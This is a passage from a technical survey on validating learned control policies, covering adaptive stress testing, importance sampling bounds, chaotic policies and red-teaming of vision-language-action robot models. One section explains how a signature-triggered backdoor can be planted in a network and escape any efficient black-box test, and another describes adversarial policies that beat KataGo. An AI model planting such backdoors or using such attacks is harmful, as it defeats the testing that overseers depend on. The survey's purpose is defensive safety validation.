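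Coquelin and Munos analyse a larger bonus that grows exponentially with the number of steps still to come. It rules out the tower of exponentials, but the guarantee contains a factor of about $2.4^D$, or $10^{19}$ for 50 steps. Treating every complete path as a separate option also works, but the search effort grows in proportion to the number of paths. Their most efficient method cuts off whole branches early, which is safe only if the paths within a branch have similar rewards.

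### The Monte Carlo floor

AST's tree search can't do as badly as the chain suggests, because some of its episodes are plain Monte Carlo samples. Whenever progressive widening adds a new seed at the root, the search also picks every later seed at random, so the whole episode is a draw from the disturbance model. The timing of these episodes depends only on the number of iterations, so no property of the policy can make the search skip them. Lee and colleagues included the feature that produces these episodes for another reason.

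After $N$ iterations, the search has run about $kN^\alpha$ such episodes. With Lee and colleagues' settings, $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, 2,000 iterations contain about 320 of them. If an episode from the chosen start fails with probability $p$, plain Monte Carlo needs $1/p$ episodes on average, and tree search contains that many after

$$N = \left(\frac{1}{kp}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

iterations. In the braking example, where $p$ is 3.2 in 100,000, that is about 440,000. The other episodes in the tree will usually find a failure much sooner, but this figure holds even if all of them are wasted.

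Suppose that half of all seeds continue at each step of the 16-step chain and half stop. The plain episodes alone would then find the full reward after roughly a million iterations, instead of the $10^{7{,}500}$ that the tree rule alone could need. The plain episodes also ensure convergence, which the published proof does not establish. AST keeps the best path it has seen, and with unlimited random episodes that path eventually comes arbitrarily close to the best failure, provided that paths near that failure have a probability above zero.

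The floor weakens as failures become rarer, because new seeds make up a shrinking share of the episodes. They are 16% of the first 2,000 iterations but only 7% of the first 440,000. A tester can avoid this by reserving a fixed share $r$ of all episodes for plain Monte Carlo. If each episode is a plain one with probability $r$, it finds a failure with probability at least $rp$, so the average wait is at most

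$$\frac{1}{rp}$$

episodes, whatever the policy and however badly the rest of the search performs. After $3/(rp)$ episodes, the chance of having found a failure is at least 95%.

| Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo, average episodes | Tree search, iterations containing as many plain episodes | Any search with a 10% share, average episodes at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 in 100,000 | 32,000 | 440,000 | 320,000 |
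| 1 in a million | 1 million | 26 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 million | 5.8 billion | 1 billion |

Reserving 10% makes the guided part of the search take about 11% longer, a small slowdown in exchange for never being more than ten times slower than plain Monte Carlo. In IRTest, Yang and colleagues already draw one case in five from the operating distribution, so its average wait is at most five times that of plain Monte Carlo.

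The search of Uesato and colleagues has no floor, because it runs only the highest-scoring of $n$ random candidates. If a configuration outranks a fraction $u$ of all others, the search runs it $nu^{n-1}$ times as often as plain Monte Carlo would. With 1,000 candidates, it runs a configuration at the edge of the top 0.1% about 370 times as often, but one at the edge of the top 1% only about 1/23 as often. It would practically never run a configuration of average rank, so it would miss a failure that the predictor scores as average. Running one random candidate in every ten episodes would restore the floor.

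The floor also lets us draw a conclusion from a search that finds no failures. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows as more sampling finds no failures, and we can use the plain episodes to calculate by how much. In the 82 aircraft encounters where AST found no near collision, each search included about 320 plain episodes. By the $3/p$ rule, these support a near-collision rate below about 1% from each of those starts. The other 1,680 episodes in each search probably tested the system harder, but nobody can convert them into a figure without further assumptions.

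This protection covers only failures that can occur from the initial states included in the search, so each reserved episode should sample a new initial state as well as new disturbances.

### What a Gaussian process can promise

Moss and colleagues write that the exploration rule in Bayesian safety validation eventually explores the whole space of configurations. A learned policy can't invalidate this guarantee if the kernel is fixed, because the surrogate's uncertainty then doesn't depend on the outcomes of the runs.

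To promise anything after a finite number of runs, the theory needs to know how complicated the unknown function is. Each kernel assigns a complexity $B$ to every function. If runs return exact values, the prediction $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ at every untested configuration satisfy

$$|f(c) - \mu(c)| \;\le\; B\,\sigma(c).$$

If a pass scores 0, a failure scores 1, and every run so far has passed, then the prediction is 0 everywhere, and a failure at $c$ is possible only if $B\sigma(c)$ is at least 1. Once the tester has reduced the uncertainty $\sigma$ below $1/B$ everywhere, no failure can remain, so a finite number of simulations would prove safety.

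The difficulty lies in $B$. For the rough kernel and a single setting, and leaving out a term that is small for narrow features,

$$B^2 \approx \frac{\ell}{2}\int f'(c)^2\,dc,$$

where $\ell$ is the length scale. A function that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width $w$ adds $\ell/(2w)$ to $B^2$. If the length scale equals the full range of the setting, a climb over a tenth of the range adds 5, and one over a thousandth adds 500. An outcome that jumps straight from pass to fail has no width at all, so $B$ is infinite and the inequality promises nothing. The smooth kernel is stricter still, because it gives a finite complexity only to functions without any corners or jumps. Moss and colleagues' logit transformation changes the height of the jump but doesn't remove it.

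A random policy may escape this, because its failure probability can rise gradually from one configuration to the next even though each run simply passes or fails. But the tester would still have to know $B$ in advance. For a narrow peak that rises to 1 and falls back to 0 over a total width $w$, $B^2$ is about $2\ell/w$, and the tester has to space the runs about $w$ apart to push the uncertainty below $1/B$. Any smaller value of $B$ would assume that no peak this narrow exists. The guarantee therefore depends on an assumption about how narrow a peak can be, and testing can't confirm that assumption without runs at that same spacing.

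Without such an assumption, no method can guarantee finding a failure without an exhaustive search. Suppose that failures fill a box covering 5% of the range of each setting, and that runs outside it reveal nothing about where it is. If the space is divided into boxes of this size, then until a run lands in a given box, a policy that fails only there produces the same results as a policy that never fails. To be certain of finding the failure, a search therefore needs at least one run in every box.

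| Settings | Boxes to visit |
|---|---|
| 2 | 400 |
| 4 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 26 billion |
| 24 | about $10^{31}$ |

This count applies to tree search, neural adversaries and every kind of surrogate. Any method that finds such a failure sooner must use a clue, such as a miss distance that shrinks near the box or a training record that points towards it. How much these clues help depends on how regular the policy is.

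### Chaos in trained policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ to measure how strongly trained policies magnify small differences. If two episodes start a tiny distance apart, that distance changes roughly like $e^{\lambda t}$ over $t$ steps, so the episodes converge when $\lambda$ is negative and separate when it is positive. If they separate but stay within a bounded region, the system is chaotic.

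They trained three algorithms on seven simulated tasks, then estimated the exponents for each trained policy over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states. In one example, they changed the initial torso angle of a walking robot by at most 0.0005 degrees. The episodes had clearly separated after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied widely, even though neither the policy nor the simulator contained any randomness.

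| Tasks | Two algorithms without a world model | Dreamer V3, which learns a world model |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a point, balancing a pole, swinging a pole up | stable | mildly chaotic |
| Standing, walking and running robots | chaotic | chaotic |

The exponent was zero in every task when no policy was acting, so the policies created the sensitivity. In the harder tasks the total reward was also sensitive, and plotting it against the starting state produced a fractal, with sharp peaks and valleys at ever smaller scales.

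Chaos limits what we can infer from a passing run about runs that start nearby. If a difference doubles every five steps, it grows about a million-fold in 100 steps. Two starts that agree to six decimal places can then lead to unrelated episodes, and a surrogate would need test points that close together to predict one outcome from the other. Chaos can also make a replay diverge from the original run. The order in which a processor adds numbers can change the last digit of a result, so the same seeds may produce a different episode on another machine. Saving the full sequence of states as well as the seeds at least preserves a record of the failure.

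But chaotic motion need not cause failures. A robot may place its feet differently in every episode and never fall. Random disturbances also help the tester. Each outcome may depend on the sixth decimal place of the starting pose, but the failure probability $q(c)$ averages over many disturbances, so it can still change slowly from pose to pose. This may be why Uesato and colleagues could predict falls from the pose alone, in a task at least as complex as the chaotic ones. A surrogate that predicts probabilities is therefore less affected by chaos than a search for one exact sequence of disturbances.

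Young and Pugeault made Dreamer V3 policies less chaotic and more resistant to sensor noise by adding a penalty for diverging states during training. A developer who expects to test a policy heavily could use such a penalty to make the tests more informative.

### Neural adversaries and the game of Go

A neural-network adversary has no convergence guarantee comparable to the one for tree search. Training improves its disturbances in small steps, so it can settle on a strategy that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists. It also has no reliable lower bound on its chance of finding a failure, because it usually draws disturbances from a distribution that narrows during training and may rarely produce anything outside that strategy by the end.

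In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of games. It plays Go badly, but it wins by luring KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger that amateur players easily learn to recognise.

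*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had begun starting a small share of its training games from positions typical of the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues put another copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary searched for weaknesses and the program learned to defend against them. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of network, a vision transformer. In the table, search effort is the number of positions the program examines before each move, and about 64 is enough for superhuman play.

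| Program | Adversary | Search effort | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | last adversary of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | adversary trained afresh | 512 | 81% |

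The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks. The fresh adversary in the last row needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it beat.

The nine rounds also show how an adversary can miss a real weakness. In rounds five, six and eight, the adversary won relatively few games and the program looked robust, so a tester who stopped after round five would have missed the problem. The adversary from the ninth round later beat all three versions, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck.

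The successful ring attacks differ in ways that hardly matter to a human player, such as the size of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. KataGo learned to defend against one variant and still lost to the next. Passing a test on one kind of situation was poor evidence about similar situations. The Gaussian process bounds assume that this kind of irregularity does not occur.

The weakness seems to persist. In August 2026, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that deliberately chaotic, foolish-looking play can beat the strongest Go programs, even when the program has a nine-stone head start, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This was one very strong player's remark, not a controlled test.

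Go is a harder case than the control tasks because the adversary may play any legal move, however strange, while AST penalises unlikely disturbances. The adversary could also query KataGo's network while planning moves, which gave it more information than a black-box tester gets from outcomes alone. The defences also helped somewhat. The final ring attack won 56% of games, compared with 97% before, and *Beyond the Board* reports that the new attacks took more computation to find than attacks on an undefended KataGo. Most of the successful attacks belonged to one family, so a tester who had found one would have known roughly where to look for the others.

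### Faults that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have proved a stronger negative result for policies in general. If digital signatures are secure, whoever trains a network can plant a fault that no efficient black-box test will find. The altered network checks whether its input contains a valid signature, a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It does whatever the planter chose if the signature is there, and otherwise behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input that triggers the fault would mean forging a signature, which nobody can do in a practical amount of time.

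The proof concerns classifiers, but the idea carries over to a control policy whose observations have room for a signature, as camera images do. Neither an adversary nor a surrogate could guide the search to the signature that triggers the failure, because an episode that nearly contains it looks like any other pass. The Monte Carlo floor still holds, but if the trigger is as hard to guess as 128 random bits, the average wait is about $10^{38}$ episodes.

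Signature-checking networks and the 16-step chain show that no guarantee can cover every possible network, but they don't show that training on driving or walking produces networks of this kind. Ordinary policies aren't trained to check signatures, and the chain is artificial because it rewards the search for giving up at every step. The policies studied so far also differ from these constructions in several respects. The moon lander failures that Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped were clustered, Uesato and colleagues' predictor found falls in a few dozen episodes, and two of the three algorithms in Young and Pugeault's study were stable on simple tasks.

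This reply is sound for a team testing its own policy, but it is only about typical cases, and KataGo's weakness was neither planted nor expected. It also doesn't help someone who buys a finished policy from a supplier they don't trust. That buyer's policy could realistically contain a planted fault, and no amount of black-box testing can rule that out. The only remedies are separate from testing, such as supervising the training or retraining the policy from scratch.

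## Which guarantees about the failure probability survive

A search for failures makes them far more common than they would be in operation, so the fraction of search episodes that fail does not show how often the policy will fail in operation. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Its central guarantee holds for every policy, learned or hand-written, but it concerns the average over many repetitions of the same test, and a tester normally runs the test once.

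### The weighted estimate and its two conditions

The tester draws configurations from a proposal $\pi(c)$ instead of the operating distribution $p(c)$, runs the policy from each one and computes

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(c_i)\,y_i, \qquad w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{\pi(c)},$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 if it passes. A configuration that the proposal draws 50 times as often as it would occur in operation gets a weight of 1/50, which cancels the excess. With $q(c)$ again standing for the probability of failure from configuration $c$, the average of the estimate over many tests is

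$$\mathbb{E}[\hat P] = \int \pi(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{\pi(c)}\,q(c)\,dc = \int p(c)\,q(c)\,dc = P_{\text{fail}}.$$

The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning right on average, if two conditions hold. The proposal must have some chance of drawing every configuration from which the policy can fail, because weighting cannot correct for failures that can never be drawn. The tester must also be able to compute the weights. Under these conditions, the estimate is unbiased even if the network behaves irregularly and the surrogate behind the proposal is wrong.

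Uesato and colleagues meet both conditions by drawing a configuration from the operating distribution and keeping it with probability $\hat q(c)^{\alpha}$, where $\hat q$ is the output of their failure probability predictor and $\alpha$ is a constant. Every configuration has a chance of being kept as long as the predictor never outputs exactly zero. The weight for a kept configuration is $Z/\hat q(c)^{\alpha}$, where $Z$ is the average of $\hat q^{\alpha}$ over the operating distribution. Computing $Z$ takes many evaluations of the predictor but no episodes.

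### The square-root rule

It may seem best to draw configurations in proportion to the failures they cause, $p(c)\,q(c)$. This is correct if each configuration always gives the same outcome. When outcomes are random, Uesato and colleagues prove that the proposal with the lowest variance is instead

$$\pi^*(c) \;\propto\; p(c)\,\sqrt{q(c)}.$$

The variance of one weighted outcome is $\int p^2 q/\pi \, dc - P_{\text{fail}}^2$, which the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows is smallest when $\pi \propto p\sqrt{q}$. The square root appears because extra runs help most where outcomes vary most, and the standard deviation of a rare yes-or-no outcome is about $\sqrt{q}$.

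In the earlier humanoid example, one starting pose in 1,000 is hard and leads to a fall once in 200 episodes. The other poses lead to a fall once in 200,000, so each group causes half of all falls. The table compares three proposals that use the true failure probabilities.

| Configurations drawn in proportion to | Episodes from hard poses | Falls per million episodes | Episodes needed for a 10% error |
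|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ (plain Monte Carlo) | 0.1% | 10 | 10 million |
| $p\sqrt q$ | 3% | 160 | 5.3 million |
| $p\,q$ | 50% | 2,500 | 10 million |

Drawing poses in proportion to the falls they cause produces 250 times as many falls as plain Monte Carlo, but the estimate is no more accurate. The extra falls all come from hard poses. Only half of the episodes now start from ordinary poses, so falls from those poses become rarer and each one counts double, which makes their half of the estimate noisier. The two methods are exactly equally accurate whenever every configuration can fail.

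Even the best proposal here needs about half as many episodes as plain Monte Carlo, because half of the falls come from ordinary poses that no predictor can tell apart. If ordinary poses never led to a fall, the square-root rule would need about 20,000 episodes, compared with 20 million for plain Monte Carlo.

The rule corresponds to $\alpha = 1/2$ in Uesato and colleagues' procedure. They suggest a larger $\alpha$ may work better if the predictor overestimates the failure probability, and a smaller $\alpha$ if the predictor underestimates it.

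### Estimates for the driving and humanoid policies

Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes each method needs to estimate the true failure probability to within a factor of three 95% of the time.

| Task | Plain Monte Carlo | Importance sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 15-fold |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |

The same predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to find a first failure by a factor of 198 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid. The reduction is much smaller for estimating the failure probability because that requires far better coverage.

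Uesato and colleagues take these results as evidence of good coverage, because the weighted estimates would vary widely if some kind of failure were badly undersampled. But they could confirm that the estimates were accurate only because they had measured the failure probabilities separately, using plain Monte Carlo with 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. The humanoid check alone took about 40 times as many episodes as plain Monte Carlo needs to estimate the probability within a factor of three. A tester who can run that many episodes doesn't need importance sampling, so anyone who does need it has to assume that the coverage is good.

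That trust has some basis. A predictor trained on weaker versions of a policy usually overestimates the danger, which keeps it from neglecting configurations. The humanoid predictor also raises its output for poses unlike any in its training data. But Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor does underestimate the danger of some configurations, the estimated failure probability will often be too low.

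### How an unbiased estimate misleads

Suppose a policy fails once in 10,000 episodes. A tenth of that probability lies in a region where the surrogate predicts failure, and the proposal places half its draws there. The other nine tenths lie in a region where the surrogate predicts no failure, and the proposal places one draw in a million there. The policy always fails in both regions and never anywhere else. The importance-sampling estimate is unbiased because the proposal can draw from both regions and the tester knows the weights.

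The tester runs 10,000 episodes. The chance that any of them lands in the missed region is about 1%. If one does, it gets a weight of 90, because episodes land in that region 90 times more often in operation than under the proposal.

| | About 99 tests in 100 | About 1 test in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from the missed region | 0 | 1 |
| Estimated failure probability | 1 in 100,000 | 9 in 1,000 |
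| Compared with the truth | a tenth | 90 times |
| Apparent relative error | 1% | about 100% |

The estimates from these two outcomes average out to the true failure probability, but no single test gives an estimate close to it. The usual test misses the policy's main fault but looks very accurate, with about 5,000 observed failures and an apparent error of 1%. In the rare test that includes the main fault, one episode accounts for nearly the whole estimate. That makes the result look unreliable, and a careless tester might discard the episode as an outlier.

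Standard checks on the weights don't reveal the missed region. The effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$, falls when a few large weights dominate, but in the usual test it would be about 5,000 out of 10,000, which is healthy. The weights of all episodes, including passes, should average 1. Without the missed region they average 0.9999, a difference too small to detect given random variation of about 1%.

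Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, prove for a simple case that importance sampling can miss a whole set of failures and still appear accurate. The input follows the standard normal distribution, and the system fails if the input is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The proposal is a normal distribution centred on the upper threshold. With a moderate number of runs, the estimate almost always settles near the probability of the upper failures alone, and its apparent error is small. If the thresholds are 4 and −3, for example, that is about 1/44 of the true value, and the chance of drawing even one low failure in 10,000 runs is about 1 in 80 million.

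The same thing can happen with a learned proposal. In one of Arief and colleagues' experiments, the cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of two failure regions. Its estimates were consistently about half the true probability, often with an apparent error below 5%. The method did well with two normal distributions, so the problem was that the first proposal was too simple. But a tester doesn't know in advance how many failure regions there are.

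An estimate can also have infinite variance. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, trace this to proposals that fit the failures too closely. If a standard normal input causes a failure whenever it exceeds 4, nearly all failures lie just above 4, with a variance of 0.05. A normal proposal fitted to them is just as narrow, so it almost never draws the more extreme failures, and their weights grow without limit. They prove that the estimate's variance stays finite if every component of the proposal is wide enough. With a single input, this means each component's variance is more than half the operating variance.

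They also warn that an estimate with finite variance can still be unstable when the number of runs is limited. This happens in the missed-region example, where the variance is finite. Lorek and colleagues quote the statistician Art Owen, who calls importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well".

### What a share of plain episodes can guarantee

An established safeguard is the defensive mixture, a proposal that sometimes draws from the operating distribution itself. If it does so with probability $\delta$ and otherwise draws from the guided proposal $\pi_s$, every weight has an upper limit:

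$$w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{(1-\delta)\,\pi_s(c) + \delta\,p(c)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\delta}.$$

With a 10% share of plain episodes, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how far a single episode can distort the estimate. Reserving this share is the same technique as the Monte Carlo floor for finding failures.

The missed region is still hard to find when plain episodes are mixed in. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 33,000 episodes for a 95% chance of drawing from that region at least once. If only one episode in ten is plain, the same chance takes about 330,000 episodes in total. With 10,000 episodes in total, about nine tests in ten would still put the failure probability at a tenth of its true value.

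The cap on the weights does, however, allow a statement about a single test. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use it to derive an upper bound on the failure probability. With probability at least $1-\beta$,

$$P_{\text{fail}} \;\le\; \hat P + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta},$$

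where $\hat V$ is the observed variance of the weighted outcomes. The bound assumes nothing about the policy or the quality of the surrogate, so it holds for any neural network.

In the usual test of the missed-region example, the first two terms are tiny, and the last is 0.86% at 95% confidence. The bound is correct but 86 times the true failure probability. The tester could get a tighter bound by ignoring the guided episodes. If none of the roughly 1,000 plain episodes failed, the $3/p$ rule would put the failure probability below 0.3%. If all 10,000 episodes had been plain and none had failed, the rule would put it below 0.03%.

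A tester who assumes nothing about where the failures lie cannot use $N$ guided episodes to certify a failure probability below about $3/N$, whatever formula or surrogate they use. The proposal and the operating distribution both sum to 1, so a proposal that draws some configurations more often than plain Monte Carlo must draw others less often. For any given probability, there is therefore a region that has that probability under the operating distribution and that the proposal draws no more often than plain Monte Carlo would. If the policy fails only in that region, $N$ guided episodes are no more likely to reveal the fault than $N$ plain ones.

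Guidance can still tighten a bound when failures are common enough that $3/N$ is small compared with their probability. Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a car that has to brake behind another, with a failure probability of 0.845%, and on a simulated quadrotor, with a true failure probability of about 1.37%. For the quadrotor, a million episodes gave a bound of 1.38% at 99.9999% confidence, against 1.43% from plain Monte Carlo. Their surrogate missed some of the quadrotor's failures, but 85% of the episodes were drawn by plain Monte Carlo, which covered those failures. Neither system used a learned policy, and plain Monte Carlo would have produced thousands of failures in the same number of episodes.

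Uesato and colleagues propose running the plain and guided estimators side by side as a different safeguard. The tester uses the plain estimate if its episodes include several failures, and the guided estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as much computation as plain Monte Carlo. But when the plain episodes include no failures, the tester must rely on the guided estimate, which may miss some kinds of failure. It would be safer to report both the guided estimate and the upper bound on the failure probability from the plain episodes.

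### A tighter bound that depends on the policy

Arief and colleagues get below the $3/N$ limit by assuming that if a case fails, every case at least as extreme in all its inputs also fails. Under this assumption, one passed test rules out failure in every case that is no more extreme in any input. For example, if a car brakes safely at 20 metres per second on a road with a certain amount of ice, it also brakes safely at any lower speed with less ice.

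Their method uses this in two stages:

1. Run the system on a first batch of cases and train a neural network to separate passes from failures. Then shift the network's threshold until everything it labels safe lies inside the boxes that the passes have cleared. The region that it labels dangerous now contains every possible failure.
2. Estimate the probability of that dangerous region by importance sampling. An optimiser can read the region's shape from the network, so it finds the most likely point in each part of the region and gives the proposal one component for each.

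The result is an upper bound on the failure probability. A poorly trained network makes the bound looser but leaves it valid, because the dangerous region still contains all the failures. In one experiment, the method gave valid bounds for probabilities as low as $4 \times 10^{-24}$. Using the boxes without a network gave bounds up to about 100 times looser.

Unlike the two conditions for an unbiased estimate, this assumption is about the policy, and learned policies may violate it. The taxiing network of Julian and colleagues let the aircraft reach the edge only when it crossed the centre line in a gap between two painted dashes, so the danger did not steadily rise or fall as the starting point moved along the taxiway. A tester can refute the assumption by finding a pass that is more extreme than a known failure, but no number of tests can confirm it. If a policy fails in a narrow region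 among milder cases, a pass in a more extreme case would falsely certify that region as safe.

### Why a path likelihood is not a failure probability

Adaptive stress testing reports the density of a single path for each failure it finds, which a reader can easily mistake for the probability of failure. Lipkis and Agogino warn in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* that such figures can make a system look exceptionally safe.

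The braking example shows how large the gap can be. A collision has a probability of 3.2 in 100,000, and the most likely path to it has a density of about $8.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Suppose the car takes 50 readings instead of four, and we raise the total error needed for a collision so that the probability of a collision stays the same. The density of the most likely path then falls to about $4 \times 10^{-24}$ because the errors are spread over more steps.

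### Turning an adversary into a proposal

The path that AST finds still helps estimate the failure probability, because it shows where a proposal distribution should draw its disturbances. Lipkis and Agogino centre the disturbance model on that path. In the braking example with four readings, this raises the mean of each error from 0 to 2, and half of the episodes end in a collision. About 450 episodes are then enough to estimate the collision probability to within 10%, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

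A surrogate that scores only starting situations could not achieve this, since every start in the example is equally dangerous. But the advantage depends on the failures forming one region. If they form several regions, a proposal centred on the most likely failure can miss the others, as in Arief and colleagues' proof. Lipkis and Agogino therefore combine several failure paths. They pick one at random for each episode and follow it to the end, because switching between a path that pushes left and one that pushes right would make the pushes cancel out.

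They also use a neural adversary that chooses each disturbance based on the system's current state, so that one proposal can cover many starting situations. They tested it on a simple landing problem in which gusts push an aircraft sideways over ten steps and the aircraft does nothing to correct its course. A formula gives the true failure probability, $4.02 \times 10^{-13}$. They trained the adversary on 25,000 episodes, then used it as the proposal for another 10 million, which gave an estimate of $3.25 \times 10^{-13}$. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than a trillion episodes, on average, to produce one failure.

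The estimate was only 19% too low, but its standard deviation was 42% of its value, which is large after 10 million episodes. A likely reason is that the proposal changed the gusts but not the starting positions. In a typical failure, the aircraft starts more than five standard deviations from the centre line, which happens in only about six of 10 million ordinary starts. The adversary therefore had to produce most failures from positions closer to the centre line, with stronger gusts than a typical failure involves. Shifting the starting positions as well would probably have made the estimate much more precise.

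Lipkis and Agogino report that partly trained adversaries consistently underestimate the failure probability. They recommend checking that training has converged and taking an upper bound from plain Monte Carlo, even if it finds no failures.

### Weights that multiply at every step

A proposal over disturbances needs a weight for the whole sequence. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show that it is a product of one ratio per step:

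$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The probabilities of the policy's actions and of the simulator's responses appear in both the operating distribution and the proposal, so they cancel in the importance weight. The tester can therefore compute the weight without access to the policy's internals, even if the policy chooses some actions at random.

Unlike AST, Delecki and colleagues train their proposal to match the whole distribution of failures instead of the single most likely one. The proposal is a neural network that takes the current state and outputs a normal distribution for the next disturbance. Training alternates between two operations:

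1. The current proposal generates new sequences of disturbances. Each one competes with a sequence from a stored set, and replaces it with a probability that depends on their weights and on how close each came to failing.
2. The network adjusts to make the sequences in the stored set more likely.

Almost every sequence is safe at first, so the method uses a graded score for near misses to get started. On a pendulum that can tip over in either direction, the proposal learned to push in the direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it found both kinds of failure. Across four test systems, the method gave more accurate estimates than plain Monte Carlo and earlier forms of importance sampling.

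In long episodes, a few samples can dominate the estimate because each episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If the ratio at each step has a mean of 1 and a variance of only 0.1, and the steps are independent, the mean squared weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, after 50 steps and about 190 million after 200.

Mixing in ordinary disturbances step by step provides little protection against large weights. Lipkis and Agogino draw an ordinary disturbance with probability 5% at each step, which caps the ratio for that step at 20. Over ten steps, the cap on the whole weight is $20^{10}$, or about 10 trillion, and an episode made up entirely of ordinary disturbances almost never occurs. If the tester instead ran a random 5% of episodes entirely with ordinary disturbances, the cap would be 20 for an episode of any length.

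### A criticality model on a walking robot

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, apply step-by-step weights to a learned policy that walks a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, over bumps and hollows and fails fairly rarely. At each step, a small neural network, the criticality model, scores 10,000 possible terrain shapes by how likely they are to make the robot fail. If any score is high enough, the proposal favours the dangerous shapes but keeps a 1% share for uniform draws. Otherwise it draws uniformly. A guard on the accumulated weight can also return the proposal to uniform sampling.

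From about 120,000 weighted episodes, He and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 3.58 in 10,000 for the original policy. Plain Monte Carlo would have produced about 43 failures in the same number of episodes, while the guided test produced at least 681. The criticality score is only a ranking, because they trained it on data with an artificially high share of failures. The skewed training data doesn't bias the estimate, which depends on the recorded weights and real outcomes.

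The confidence intervals come from resampling completed episodes, so they can't reflect a kind of failure that never appeared in them. The criticality model that guides the tests also decides what a specialist policy trains on and when it takes over from the original policy. If the model underrates the risk of a type of terrain, the robot gets less training, less help from the specialist and fewer tests on that terrain. The same error could then leave failures in the improved system and make its estimated failure probability, 1.47 in 10,000, too low. A separate set of episodes sampled without the model, or a second model used only for evaluation, would reduce this risk.

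He and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They ran only 50 weighted trials, with an effective sample size of about 12. They estimated a failure probability of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

### Probabilities read directly from a surrogate

A tester could skip the weights and average the surrogate's predictions over the operating distribution, which takes almost no time. Moss and colleagues estimate the runway detector's failure probability this way, adding up their surrogate's predictions on a grid. This estimate has no guarantee like that of importance sampling, because its error is the surrogate's average error, which more evaluations of the surrogate don't reduce. In the missed-region example, the average would still be 1 in 100,000 after a billion evaluations.

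A predictor can rank failure risks perfectly and still give an inaccurate average. In the humanoid example, a predictor that estimated a 20% chance of a fall from a hard pose, when the true chance was 0.5%, would give an average about 20 times the true failure probability. Importance sampling with the same predictor would still be unbiased, but less efficient.

Importance sampling usually requires separate runs for training the surrogate and estimating the failure probability. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* presents a method that uses every run for both. A Gaussian process predicts where the system fails, and those predictions shape the proposal. Each new run improves the Gaussian process, and its actual outcome enters the estimate. The method weights each run by comparing the operating distribution with the average of all proposals used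 so far, which keeps one poor early proposal from producing huge weights.

The method also mixes the operating distribution into every proposal. An earlier method that relied on the Gaussian process alone could miss an isolated failure region if none of its first runs landed nearby. With the mixture, the search eventually covers the whole space, and the estimate converges on the true failure probability. But the proof applies only as the number of runs grows without limit, and the method is meant for budgets of a few hundred. If a tenth of 500 runs were drawn from the operating distribution, those 50 runs would have about a 1 in 200 chance of landing even once in the missed region from the earlier example.

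## What changes between the test and deployment

Every guarantee so far concerns one fixed policy, one simulator and one disturbance model. In deployment, the policy controls a physical machine, its developers may have retrained it since the test, and real disturbances may not follow the tester's distribution.

### Retraining after a failure

A team that finds a failure usually tries to fix it by retraining the policy, and the retrained policy is, for testing purposes, a new one. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, measured the harm such a repair can do. They tested three vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their search varied 25 numbers describing a simulated scene, such as the positions of the objects, the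 camera and the lamp, and looked for scenes in which the model often failed but sometimes succeeded. They then fine-tuned each model on its own successful runs in those scenes, together with a tenth of its original training data.

| Model | Failures on ordinary tasks, before and after | Failures on difficult scenes kept out of the fine-tuning, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 3.2% → 10.4% | 45% → 44% |
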